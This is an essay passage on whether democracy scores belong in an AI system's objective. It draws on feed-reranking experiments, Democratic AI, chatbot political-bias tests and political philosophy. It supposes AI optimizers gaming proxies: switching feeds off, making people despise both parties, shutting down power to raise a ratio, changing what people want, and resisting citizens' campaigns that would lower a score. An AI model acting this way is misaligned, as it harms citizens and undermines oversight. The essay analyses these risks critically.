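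Election observers are a second example. Susan Hyde argued in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011) that once honest governments began inviting foreign observers, refusing them looked like an admission of cheating, so governments that planned to cheat invited them too. Competent observers made this risky. Hyde's earlier study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election found that the incumbent did worse at polling stations that observers visited, which suggests that their presence reduced fraud.

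Governments can lower the risk of a critical report by inviting friendlier observers. At Azerbaijan's presidential election in 2013, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe judged the count bad or very bad at 58 percent of the polling stations where it observed counting. Delegations from the European Parliament and the Council of Europe's assembly praised the same election as free, fair and transparent. An indicator that recorded only whether foreign observers were present would have given Azerbaijan full marks, while the score on an indicator that recorded their verdict would have depended on which observers the rater believed.

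### What officials could not do quickly

None of these cases is close to an experiment. Governments that try hardest to pass the MCC's scorecard may be the ones that already want reform, and those with no hope of passing have little reason to try. Comparing the two groups overstates the effect of the target unless researchers correct for that difference, which the better studies only partly did. The evidence on manipulation has a similar selection problem. The changes to China's data became public because people inside the Bank objected, and nobody can count the manipulations that went unreported.

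The cases also differ in what governments stood to lose. Targets seem to have worked best where the reform required little sacrifice from the people in power and the score closely reflected it, as with simpler business registration. Targets are harder to use for democratic rights, because rulers who improve them may lose office and the scores rest partly on judgments that others can influence.

This record is a poor guide to how quickly an AI system would find the weaknesses in a score. Governments get one MCC scorecard a year, so even those that have taken part since 2004 have had little more than twenty chances to see what worked. They also have to act through ministries that may be slow or uninterested. An AI system with an automated rater could test twenty ideas in seconds.

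Manipulation by humans also needs accomplices. Raising China's rank took several people at the Bank, some of whom were uncomfortable and later spoke to investigators. An AI system might not need anyone's help to produce a misleading report or choose which figures to submit. Its developers could keep records of its actions, which ministries often don't do for their own, but someone would have to read those records and recognize what the system was doing.

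## Experiments that gave AI systems democratic or civic goals

Nobody seems to have given an AI system the goal of raising a country's democracy score. Researchers have tried smaller versions, mostly by having language models reorder social media feeds in ways meant to benefit democracy. Others have trained systems to propose rules or statements that a group will vote for, and AI companies have begun to score their chatbots for political balance. The feed experiments are the most useful here because the researchers ranked posts by one quantity and then measured several others, so we can check whether those improved too.

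### A survey scale becomes a ranking rule

Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) proposed ranking posts by an established social-science measure instead. They chose eight attitudes that political scientists had measured in surveys of Americans: dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisanship, distrust of people in general, avoidance of the other party's supporters, and biased judgment of politicized facts.

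The surveys measured people's attitudes, but a feed consists of posts, so Jia and colleagues rated how strongly each post would promote each attitude in its readers, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). They added the eight ratings to get a total between 8 and 24. Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts from January 2023. Their agreement was 0.895 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

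In the first of three studies, in March 2023, 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans each saw one of six versions of an imitation feed or no feed. Reading the feed took about seven minutes on average. Participants then rated their feelings toward the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table compares each group's dislike (the same scale reversed) with that of people whose feed put the most engaging posts first.

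| What participants saw | Difference in dislike, in points |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 |
| Posts with high anti-democratic scores moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Posts with high scores replaced | −4.5 |
| Posts with high scores blurred behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| A balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 (not significant) |

Ranking by the scale reduced dislike of the other party by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it did no better than showing the newest posts first, which requires no model. People who saw no feed disliked the other party least, although the difference between them and the group with the reordered feed was not statistically significant. If a system's only objective had been to reduce dislike, with no limits on how, these results would have favored switching the feed off.

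None of the feeds measurably changed support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in the other party's areas or ignoring unfavorable court rulings. Jia and colleagues had predicted that this support would fall.

Human raters can't keep up with a real feed, so in the second study GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, rated 200 posts set aside for testing. Its totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals and an alpha of 0.78. Agreement on individual items varied much more. Alpha was 0.81 for dislike of the other party and 0.73 for support for violence, but only 0.32 for undemocratic candidates and close to zero for undemocratic practices. The human raters gave about 99 percent of the posts the lowest rating for support for undemocratic practices. GPT-4 disagreed with them on 27.5 percent, so it must have found some support in roughly 50 posts where they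 found none.

The instructions for that item may be partly to blame. A post gets a 2 for name-calling, emotion or exaggeration even if it supports nothing undemocratic. To get a 3, it must support an undemocratic practice and also contain name-calling and emotion or exaggeration. The instructions assign no rating to a post that politely urges governors to ignore the courts. Such posts could be rare in ordinary feeds but common where many writers know how the ranking works.

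The third study, in June 2023, tested the automated version on 558 people. Dislike was 5.5 points lower with GPT-4's ranking than with the engagement ranking, and 5.9 points lower with the human ranking. The effects were again about a quarter of a standard deviation. This time Jia and colleagues made predictions only about dislike, because the first study had found no effect on support for undemocratic practices. As in the first study, the change came mainly from people with weak party loyalties.

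### Ten days on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested the same idea on people's own X feeds. The researchers recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed. Posts that expressed four or more counted as anti-democratic or hostile, and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

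The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, it moved such posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

| Change to the feed | Exposure to the targeted posts | Warmth toward the other party (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts moved down | 91% lower | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) |
| Posts added | 23% higher | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |

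Piccardi and colleagues compared these effects to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness when it contained fewer of these posts, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers found no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X.

The experiment changed feeds in both directions and attitudes moved accordingly, which is good evidence that exposure to such posts affects how people feel about the other party. It also suggests a limit on what this form of ranking can do, because the extension had already removed about nine-tenths of the targeted posts from view. A more powerful ranker with the same posts and target would have had little left to remove.

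Writers could exploit the four-attitude threshold. A post that supported violence, undemocratic practices and an undemocratic candidate would express only three of the eight attitudes, so it would keep its position unless the model detected a fourth. Another post could meet the threshold by expressing dislike, distrust, avoidance and a biased reading of the facts, without advocating anything undemocratic. This probably mattered little during the ten-day experiment, because the people who wrote the posts didn't know about it.

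### Six months on three platforms

The largest test so far is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition in which a panel of experts judged ranking algorithms submitted by researchers. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. The experiment ran for about six months around the 2024 election.

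Its main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other. The researchers measured this by combining feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people were having friends in each party.

| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
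| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered posts with insults, moral outrage and similar features | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 news sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

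Across all five algorithms, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. On the thermometers alone, the gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues had listed ten main outcomes in advance, and even if the algorithms had no effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. However, all five algorithms moved polarization in the same direction, and the experiment on X had found a similar effect.

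The gap narrowed partly because participants came to like their own party less. If someone rates their own party at 80 and the other at 20, a corruption scandal that lowers the first rating to 50 halves the gap without improving their view of the other party. Losing some loyalty might be healthy, but a system rewarded for closing the gap would do equally well by making people despise both parties.

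Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news, which even the Add News algorithm didn't improve. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and two algorithms accounted for most of that decline, including Add News, which had the largest effect on polarization. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell a little, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day.

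More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, which makes the comparison between them more reliable. Still, the results describe people who were willing to keep a research tool in their browser for months.

Stray and colleagues found problems with the scorers before the rankings went live. They dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly detected comment length, and others, including one for profanity, because they flagged too many constructive posts. For Diverse Approval, they used a language model to predict what average Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, but did not systematically validate its predictions. Budak (2026), one of the experiment's designers, described the difficulty of constructing outcomes and the project's reliance on toxicity scores in a talk, *The Prosocial Ranking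 Challenge*.

Someone also had to choose how much each score would count. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" took a post's score for bridging qualities and subtracted half its toxicity score and half its score on a group of features labeled "persuasion". A gain of 0.1 in bridging therefore offset an increase of 0.2 in toxicity. Moral outrage lowered a post's rank, whether the writer was angry about an invented scandal or a real case of police violence.

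### Whether dislike can stand in for democratic attitudes

All three projects mainly measured how people feel about the other party. That would be a reasonable proxy for democratic health if people who came to dislike their opponents less also became less willing to cheat them. Several research groups have tested whether this happens.

Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, ran three experiments with 8,385 people in all. They used treatments already known to reduce dislike:

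- Some participants wrote about someone from the other party whom they liked and respected.
- Some guessed what the other party's supporters thought about a policy and then saw their real answers.
- Some watched a video about the friendship between Joe Biden, a Democrat, and John McCain, a Republican, while a control group watched one about the history of neckties.

Each treatment made people 2 to 4 points warmer toward the other party, about as much as the experiment on X did. Participants also treated the other side somewhat better in games with real money. But they were no less willing to support an anti-democratic candidate, redrawing districts to weaken the other party's votes, or violence.

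Larger changes in feeling have not produced a clear effect either. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) ran five experiments with 12,341 people. In one method, described in *Putting the affect into affective polarisation*, participants played a game with someone they believed was an unusually generous supporter of the other party. The treatments reversed the equivalent of three decades of rising dislike, but the researchers found no evidence that this affected a range of political outcomes. Only answers to general questions about personal relations improved.

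In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (2022), Santoro and Broockman arranged conversations between supporters of different parties. They found no evidence that the conversations improved any of nine outcomes relevant to democratic accountability, including whether people would reject candidates of their own party who violated democratic norms.

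The best evidence comes from a *megastudy*, an experiment that tests many treatments at once on the same outcomes. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) selected 25 treatments from 252 proposals and tested them on 32,059 people. They measured the same eight attitudes that Jia and colleagues turned into a scale for posts.

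| Outcome | Treatments that reduced it significantly | Largest reduction, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party | 23 of 25 | 10.5 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 6 of 25 | 5.8 |
| Support for partisan violence | 5 of 25 | 2.8 |

Treatments that did well on one outcome often did poorly on another. The next table ranks four of them by estimated effect, with 1 being the largest reduction. Small differences in rank could be due to chance.

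| Treatment | Dislike | Undemocratic practices | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of friendly contact between the parties | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Appeal to an "exhausted majority" that people in both parties share | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| Warning about the collapse of democracy | 13 | 2 | 25 |
| Correcting false beliefs about the other party's views on democracy | 7 | 1 | 3 |

A system that chose treatments by how much they reduced dislike would pick the video, which also did fairly well on the other outcomes. If the video were unavailable, it would pick the appeal to an exhausted majority, which was among the weakest treatments for both undemocratic practices and violence. The system would rank the correction of false beliefs about democracy seventh, although that was the best treatment for undemocratic practices.

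The proxy has some value. Voelkel and colleagues found that treatments that reduced dislike also tended to reduce social distrust, opposition to cooperation and, most importantly, support for undemocratic candidates. That last result is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, where support for such a candidate did not change. The megastudy tested many more treatments, some with larger effects, so it was better able to detect a weak relationship. Even so, Voelkel and colleagues concluded that dislike does not link the other attitudes together. A single total of all eight attitudes hides this, so a feed ranker could improve its total considerably by reducing name-calling while support for ignoring court rulings stayed the same.

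This is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. People who dislike the other party may be somewhat more willing to break democratic rules against it, but possibly for a separate reason, such as believing that the other party would break them first. If so, making them like their opponents would leave that belief in place, which would also explain why correcting the belief worked better.

*Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* (Druckman, Green and Iyengar, 2023) reviewed the literature and found scant evidence of a direct link between partisan dislike and democratic decline in the United States. It still considered efforts to reduce that dislike worthwhile, because the dislike has probably made governing harder. *The evolving study of political polarization* (2026) reports the more basic criticism that treating strong disagreement as a psychological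 problem can hide real disputes over power and justice. For example, people may have good reason to dislike a governing party that is dismantling the courts, and an objective that counts their dislike as damage would reward an AI system for calming them down.

Almost all of this evidence comes from single survey sessions with Americans. A feed that kept influencing how people felt for years might eventually affect what they would tolerate. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested part of this possibility and found no effect on support for violence after several months, but support for undemocratic practices was not among its ten main outcomes.

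### Rules and statements that people vote for

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues avoided an index by training a system to give people what they choose (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). They used an investment game for groups of four. Players received unequal sums of money and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund then grew, and a rule determined how it was shared.

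The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, first built simulated players that imitated how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, to find a sharing rule that would win votes. The rule rewarded players largely for the proportion of their own money they contributed, and returned very little to those who contributed less than about half. When new groups of people tried it alongside rules that humans had designed, a majority voted for it.

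This is an advantage over a fixed index, because the researchers didn't have to decide in advance what was fair. But a majority vote doesn't measure how much the losers lose. If one player starts rich and three start poor, a rule can win three votes to one by taking nearly everything from the rich player, and the AI would earn no more reward for taking somewhat less. Koster and colleagues acknowledged the danger of a tyranny of the majority. Players also couldn't propose their own rules, change the unequal starting sums or leave the group. They voted at the end of a short game, so their votes couldn't reflect effects that take years to appear, such as rich players moving their money elsewhere or paying for a campaign against the rule.

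The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI system designed to write a statement that a group will endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts several group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and shows the group the statements that do best. Members then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it.

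The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members' views tended to converge after the discussion. According to an analysis of the texts, the revised statements took account of dissenters' criticisms.

The preference for the system's statements was modest, and agreeing on a statement is much easier than agreeing on a law. Five people can all endorse fair taxes and good public services, then disagree about a budget. The researchers chose the questions, so a group couldn't decide to discuss something else. People outside the group had no vote, even if a policy would affect them. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

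During training or drafting, both systems relied on a model's predictions of what people would choose. Errors in those predictions can mislead an optimizer, just as errors in a democracy score can. Koster and colleagues and Tessler and colleagues guarded against this by asking real people at the end. Diverse Approval had no such check on each post because it relied entirely on a language model's predictions about average Republicans and Democrats.

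### Scores for political balance

In July 2025 a US executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. AI companies that want federal contracts therefore have a reason to score well on whatever neutrality test the government accepts.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) described a test using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching the same issue from opposite political sides. A language model judges whether the chatbot answered both requests equally thoroughly and helpfully. Anthropic's two leading models at the time scored about 95 percent, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and far above Meta's Llama 4, which scored 66 percent. The main judge was one of Anthropic's own models, though the company also tried others, including one from OpenAI.

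Anthropic also trains its models for this kind of balance, using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is that readers should be unable to identify the model as conservative or liberal. This is the closest a widely used system has come to using a political score as a training target, but the company described the paired test as an evaluation, not as the reward. If the reward and the test both depend on a language model's idea of balance, a high score may partly show that the two models share that idea.

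In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested models with about 500 neutral and politically charged questions on 100 topics. It used a model to score the answers for five kinds of bias, such as expressing personal political opinions or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argued in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no system can be fully neutral, because people have to make political choices when they select its data, train it and decide how it should answer, but they thought developers could usefully approximate neutrality. A paired test makes one such choice by treating equal effort as the standard. That suits a dispute over tax rates, but it works badly when one side is false. A chatbot would score well for balance if it argued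 with equal skill that an election was stolen and that the election was honest, even if the courts had found no fraud. A chatbot could also treat both sides equally by refusing to answer either, which is one reason Anthropic counts refusals separately.

These scores also measure only a chatbot's answers, and a perfectly balanced chatbot could operate in a country with no free elections. At most, the scores show whether a company's product favors one side of an existing debate.

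### How hard the systems pushed

These experiments did little to test whether their measures would hold up under optimization. The extension on X sorted or added posts that people had already written, and the algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge mostly worked with batches of a few dozen posts. None of them generated thousands of new posts to find the highest-scoring ones. Writers also had nothing to gain from adapting their posts to the measures, because each experiment reached only a tiny share of a platform's users.

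Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, since journalists and politicians would have a reason to be more constructive. That is plausible, but the same incentive would encourage them to learn what the classifier scores as constructive. A campaign could test hundreds of versions of an attack on the courts and publish the one that scores best for compassion and reasoning. Jia and colleagues warned that people could write text designed to mislead language-model rankers.

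The researchers also mostly measured outcomes close to what they had changed. They showed people fewer hostile posts and then asked how hostile those people felt. More distant outcomes, such as support for violence or undemocratic practices, usually stayed the same. Nobody measured whether participants voted differently. Even six months is short compared with the years governments typically take to weaken courts or electoral commissions.

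Koster and colleagues came closest to letting an optimizer design an institution, but that institution governed four people playing a game for small sums of money. No experiment has let a capable system choose among laws, appointments and budgets while officials, parties and voters respond to its choices. The trade-offs built into a democracy index, such as accepting less honest elections in return for a freer press, have therefore never arisen in an experiment.

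## Whether such goods belong in an AI objective at all

Measurement error is only one reason to keep democracy out of an AI system's objective. Even if V-Dem's experts never made a mistake and no government could fool them, people could still object to a system that maximized their scores.

### Who may settle what counts as democratic

Self-government includes deciding how the government should work. Citizens argue about how far judges should restrain a government, whether prisoners should vote and how much parties may spend. Building an index of democratic health means answering some of these questions, and an AI system that maximizes the index acts on those answers while citizens are still debating them.

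Jeremy Waldron, who defended Gallie's idea of contested concepts, has also written about who should decide such questions. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) and a 2006 article against judicial review, he argued that reasonable people disagree about which rights they have but still need a common decision, and that the fairest way to reach one is a vote among equals or their elected representatives. Handing the question to a supreme court doesn't remove the disagreement. Judges disagree too and also decide by majority vote, so the main difference is that far fewer people have a vote. The designers of an index have even less claim to decide than judges, who at least hear both sides and publish their reasons.

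Thomas Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argued that people's judgments about the common good are biased toward their own interests and experience, often without their noticing. If one group decides for everyone, the rest have reason to suspect that the result favors that group, even if its members are sincere. When people have an equal say, they can all see that society is treating them as equals. Even if the designers of a democracy index are fair-minded, citizens of the countries they score have no way to confirm it.

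Waldron and Christiano could probably accept an index that citizens had adopted by a fair vote, but Chantal Mouffe's work suggests a reason to worry even then. *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) argues that liberal democracy joins two traditions, individual rights and rule by the people, that can never be fully reconciled. In her view, every balance between them is the temporary result of a political struggle and excludes somebody's view. The losers need to be able to reopen the question, which is harder if the winners have written their preferred balance into a formula and presented it as a measurement.

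One reply is that constitutions also fix answers to these questions, and most democrats accept them because citizens can amend them. Legislatures adopt formulas too. Since 1941 the United States has used the method of equal proportions to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, though other reasonable methods would sometimes give a state a different number of seats. Montana challenged the formula after losing one of its two seats following the 1990 census. The Supreme Court ruled against Montana in 1992, but Congress can still replace the formula.

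This reply works well for a formula that a legislature has chosen for one narrow purpose, but much less well for an index that a company chooses for a system operating in a hundred countries. Suppose citizens of another country campaign to adopt New Zealand's rule that courts cannot strike down an act of parliament, and the change would lower their country's score for judicial constraints. A system maximizing the Liberal Democracy Index would then have an incentive to make the campaign fail, although the citizens are entitled to win it. To amend the index, people would have to overcome a system with an incentive to stop them, a difficulty that Montana never faced.

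### When people come to want the score

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a process he calls *value capture*. A person starts with rich and partly unformed values. An institution offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and the person gradually comes to reason in terms of that instead. One of Nguyen's examples is the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American law schools. Applicants once had to work out for themselves what they wanted from a legal education. Once the ranking was available, many simply wanted the highest-ranked school that would take them.

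*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) draws on Nguyen to argue that a number may represent a value accurately today and still stop it from developing, because people working to raise the number stop asking what they care about. If most people in the late nineteenth century had taken democracy to mean a high score on an index that ignored women's votes, campaigners for women's suffrage would have had one more obstacle.

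In value capture, people come to want a high score rather than the good it was meant to measure. Goodhart's law describes a different problem, in which the score stops tracking the good. People who still care about the good can notice that and complain, but after value capture they may not mind. Value capture therefore threatens the safeguard of having people judge the results independently of the measure.

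The evidence that democracy scores do this is thin. India's officials spent years trying to improve the country's rankings, but they never accepted the raters' idea of democracy, and some wanted to replace it. Economists and politicians have used GDP for decades while continuing to argue about what it leaves out. A published number can also prompt people to think. For example, readers who see a sharp fall may look up which indicators caused it.

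An AI system could make capture more likely if it also explained politics to millions of people in the terms of the index it was maximizing. Keeping the index secret might reduce that influence, but it would make the problem of authority worse, because citizens can't object to a definition they have never seen.

### What optimizing takes for granted

To set up an optimization, someone has to name a quantity to increase, the decisions that may change, and any limits on them. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that each of these choices involves value judgments, even when the designers see them as technical. Choosing which decisions may change, for example, involves an assumption about who controls them. A model might treat a regulatory fine as one number to adjust, although officials set real fines through long deliberation. If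 a system's model includes the number of supreme court judges as a variable, its designers have assumed that somebody may set that number to raise a score.

Maximizing a value also assumes that more of it is better. Schmer-Galunder objects that many values have a right amount, which depends on the situation. Courage, for instance, is a fitting response to danger, so the person who takes the greatest risks isn't the most courageous. Several parts of democracy also seem to have a right amount. Citizens can vote too rarely, but a weekly referendum would exhaust them and favor people with free time. Courts must sometimes rule against the government to check its power, but if they overruled it on everything, they would be governing in its place.

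A third assumption is that gains in one place can make up for losses in another. Schmer-Galunder draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea that some goods differ in kind, so any common scale misrepresents them. Few people would accept an equally useful stranger as a replacement for a close friend. Similarly, a freer press in the capital does not compensate a man wrongly jailed by police in the provinces, even if the country's total score rises.

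Schmer-Galunder's paper also relies on the physicist Norman Campbell's view that only things that add up, as lengths and weights do, can genuinely be measured, which would exclude justice. That requirement is too strict, because thermometers measure temperature well even though two cups of lukewarm water don't combine into a hot one. Likewise, the fact that two half-democratic countries don't combine into one full democracy doesn't show that democracy can't be measured. The objection to adding up political goods is about what people owe one another, and it would stand even if the measurements were excellent.

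Designers can avoid some of these assumptions by building a system to keep many connected variables within acceptable limits instead of maximizing one number. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, recalls the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that this is what achieving a goal means. A system built this way would have no reason to hold weekly referendums just to raise a score. Reducing optimization pressure helps less, because even a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better-scoring ordinary actions, still uses the score to decide which actions are better.

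Designers can also choose a formula that is stricter about trade-offs, such as one that scores a country by its lowest component, so that no gain in other components can make up for a loss there. But this may allow a worse trade-off elsewhere. If a country has 0.4 for freedom of expression and 0.9 for clean elections, clean elections could fall to 0.4 without lowering the country's score.

This doesn't make optimization wrong in general, but it does mean that calling a plan optimal doesn't justify it. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision can be optimal given suitable limits and a suitable objective, so a government that wanted to postpone an election could find a model in which postponement was optimal.

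### What fills the gap

A system with democracy removed from its objective still optimizes for something else. Laufer and colleagues observe that private corporations tend to optimize for profit or a proxy for it. They compare two ways for a city to provide transport. It can hire profit-maximizing companies with a contractual duty to serve poor neighborhoods, or it can give a public agency a budget and tell it to maximize access. Access and cost matter in both arrangements, but the companies have a reason to provide only what the contract requires, while the agency has a reason to provide as much access as its budget allows. Similarly, if a company's system optimizes for revenue and not democracy, democracy is protected at best by requirements like those in the transport contract.

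Sometimes it is enough to remove a harmful objective. Social media feeds are a small example. In the first experiment by Jia and colleagues, ranking posts by engagement did political harm, and showing the newest posts first avoided that harm without requiring a definition of democracy.

That solution isn't available for a chatbot, which has to choose what to write. Companies often train chatbots with a scorer that was itself trained on human ratings. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) describes this method as a way of sensing what people want. Political judgments enter the system through this training, even if nobody intended it.

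A common assumption in this kind of training is that if two answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

1/(1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

Suppose raters comparing answers about a foreign government prefer an answer with a reassuring sentence about the government's record to the same answer without it 73 percent of the time. They prefer an answer that mentions a jailed reporter to one that doesn't 62 percent of the time. The reassuring sentence is then worth a reward of about 1.0, and the mention of the reporter about 0.5. If the rewards add up, the system will prefer an answer that reassures and leaves out the reporter to one that mentions the reporter and doesn't reassure. Nobody decided that reassurance should count twice as much, and people can't look up that weight as they can the weights in V-Dem's formula.

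The best argument for including democracy explicitly is that critics can at least challenge a written formula. Without one, the system relies on a measure hidden in raters' judgments. Raters have biases, and governments can influence what they know, as in the imaginary country where the state took over the last independent television station. But these defects don't show that a system should maximize an explicit measure. A company could instead publish its instructions to raters, test for biases like the one in the example, and restrict what the system may do based on their ratings.

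Between an explicit democracy score and no mention of democracy there are several other designs, some of which don't involve maximizing anything.

### Measures of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues would measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state, as an early warning that they are losing it to AI. Their suggestions include:

- AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labor and capital;
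- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make;
- the proportion of widely consumed content that humans mainly create;
- the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

They acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside reference point for checking how well they serve people. They also leave open how to tell whether AI is helping people decide or deciding for them.

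If the figures are public, anyone can dispute them, although companies hold much of the data on their own decisions. A warning system based on these figures seems well worth building. A false reading would waste some time or give some false comfort, and investigators could follow up a worrying reading by other means.

The same measures would be easy to exploit if they were used as an objective. A company could have a manager approve every AI decision without reading it and report that humans made them all. A legislature could make its laws shorter and simpler by replacing detailed rules with a sentence that lets officials decide. The measures also track human influence rather than democracy, so a dictator who made every important decision himself, without any AI, would score very well.

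### The share of power that follows people's will

Konya and colleagues suggest an actual objective. They want powerful institutions and AI systems to bring about futures that people want, and they express this in physical terms. *Will power*, in their sense, is the rate at which energy is at work in accordance with human will, and a person's will consists of considered judgments about the future that are strong enough to lead to voluntary action. The objective is

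will power alignment = will power / total power budget

One estimate puts humanity's total power budget at about 20 terawatts, of which about 5 terawatts follow humanity's will, giving a score of 0.25.

Under the formula, the score rises to 0.30 if a dictatorship that uses 5 percent of the world's power becomes a democracy and that power starts being used as people want. Building new power stations for existing democracies would raise the score as much only if the stations added at least about 7 percent to the world's supply.

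Konya and colleagues chose a ratio because a system that maximized will power alone would not account for how fast the rest of the power grew, but a ratio also rises when its denominator falls.

| Situation | Power that follows people's will | Total power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their estimate | 5 TW | 20 TW | 0.25 |
| People gain control over more of it | 10 TW | 20 TW | 0.50 |
| A system switches off 10 TW that did not follow people's will | 5 TW | 10 TW | 0.50 |
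| A system switches off 12 TW, including 1 TW that did | 4 TW | 8 TW | 0.50 |

The last three situations have the same score, but people control more than before only in the second. In the third, nobody gains, and some people may lose a great deal. For example, a pumping station in a dictatorship may run without regard to what the public wants and still supply it with water. In the fourth, the score has doubled even though people have lost a fifth of the power that followed their will.

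A system could also change what people want, without touching the power stations. It could persuade them to endorse whatever institutions were already doing, and each person it persuaded would count as progress.

The measurement is difficult even if nobody tries to cheat. Konya and colleagues imagine a table with a row for every person and a column for every statement about the future, where each entry records how well the statement fits that person's will. If everyone on Earth contributed one statement and then spent a whole year judging statements, at ten seconds each, they would fill in only 0.04 percent of the table. A model would have to guess the rest, and an optimizer could exploit its wrong guesses.

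Combining the entries into one decision also requires a rule for handling disagreement, and Konya and colleagues take no position on what it should be. They want the record of people's will to be a public good, which would let outsiders check the data. But whoever chose the rule would still decide whose wishes prevailed, and citizens could contest that choice only if they had some power over the people who made it.

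### Democratic minimums

A designer could instead give the system another objective and forbid it to push any part of democracy below a set level. This requires much less agreement than an index does. People who disagree about how heavily to weight participation can agree that canceling elections should be forbidden. Even Christiano, who gives democratic decisions great authority, thinks that a majority loses that authority when it takes away some citizens' political rights. A legislature could set the minimums and courts could enforce them, so citizens could contest them as they contest other laws.

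The weakness of a constraint, as Laufer and colleagues note, is that the optimal solution tends to lie on its boundary. A developer who must include some rent-stabilized apartments, for example, tends to build exactly the required number. Suppose a country scores 0.9 on all five components of V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, and a system may not let any of them fall below 0.6. If eroding all five helps the system's main objective, it can lower each to 0.6 without violating the constraint. The index would fall from about 0.75 to 0.34, well below the 0.5 at which people tend to recognize a minimal electoral democracy.

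A minimum for the index as a whole would prevent that particular result. A ban on any decline would be stricter, but it would block many useful reforms. Allowing a small decline each year would only slow the erosion. At 0.02 a year, every component could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 in fifteen years.

Limits on scores also differ from limits on conduct. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished a duty not to violate rights from a goal of minimizing violations. Someone with that goal might frame an innocent man to prevent a riot in which more people would suffer. Similarly, a system whose goal was to protect press freedom might censor one party to keep it from winning and censoring everyone else. A system with a rule against helping anyone censor the press would refuse, and it could follow the rule without estimating any country's score. But it would also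 do nothing to stop other people's censorship. That drawback seems worth accepting for a machine whose political judgment nobody has much reason to trust.

### Measures made with the people they describe

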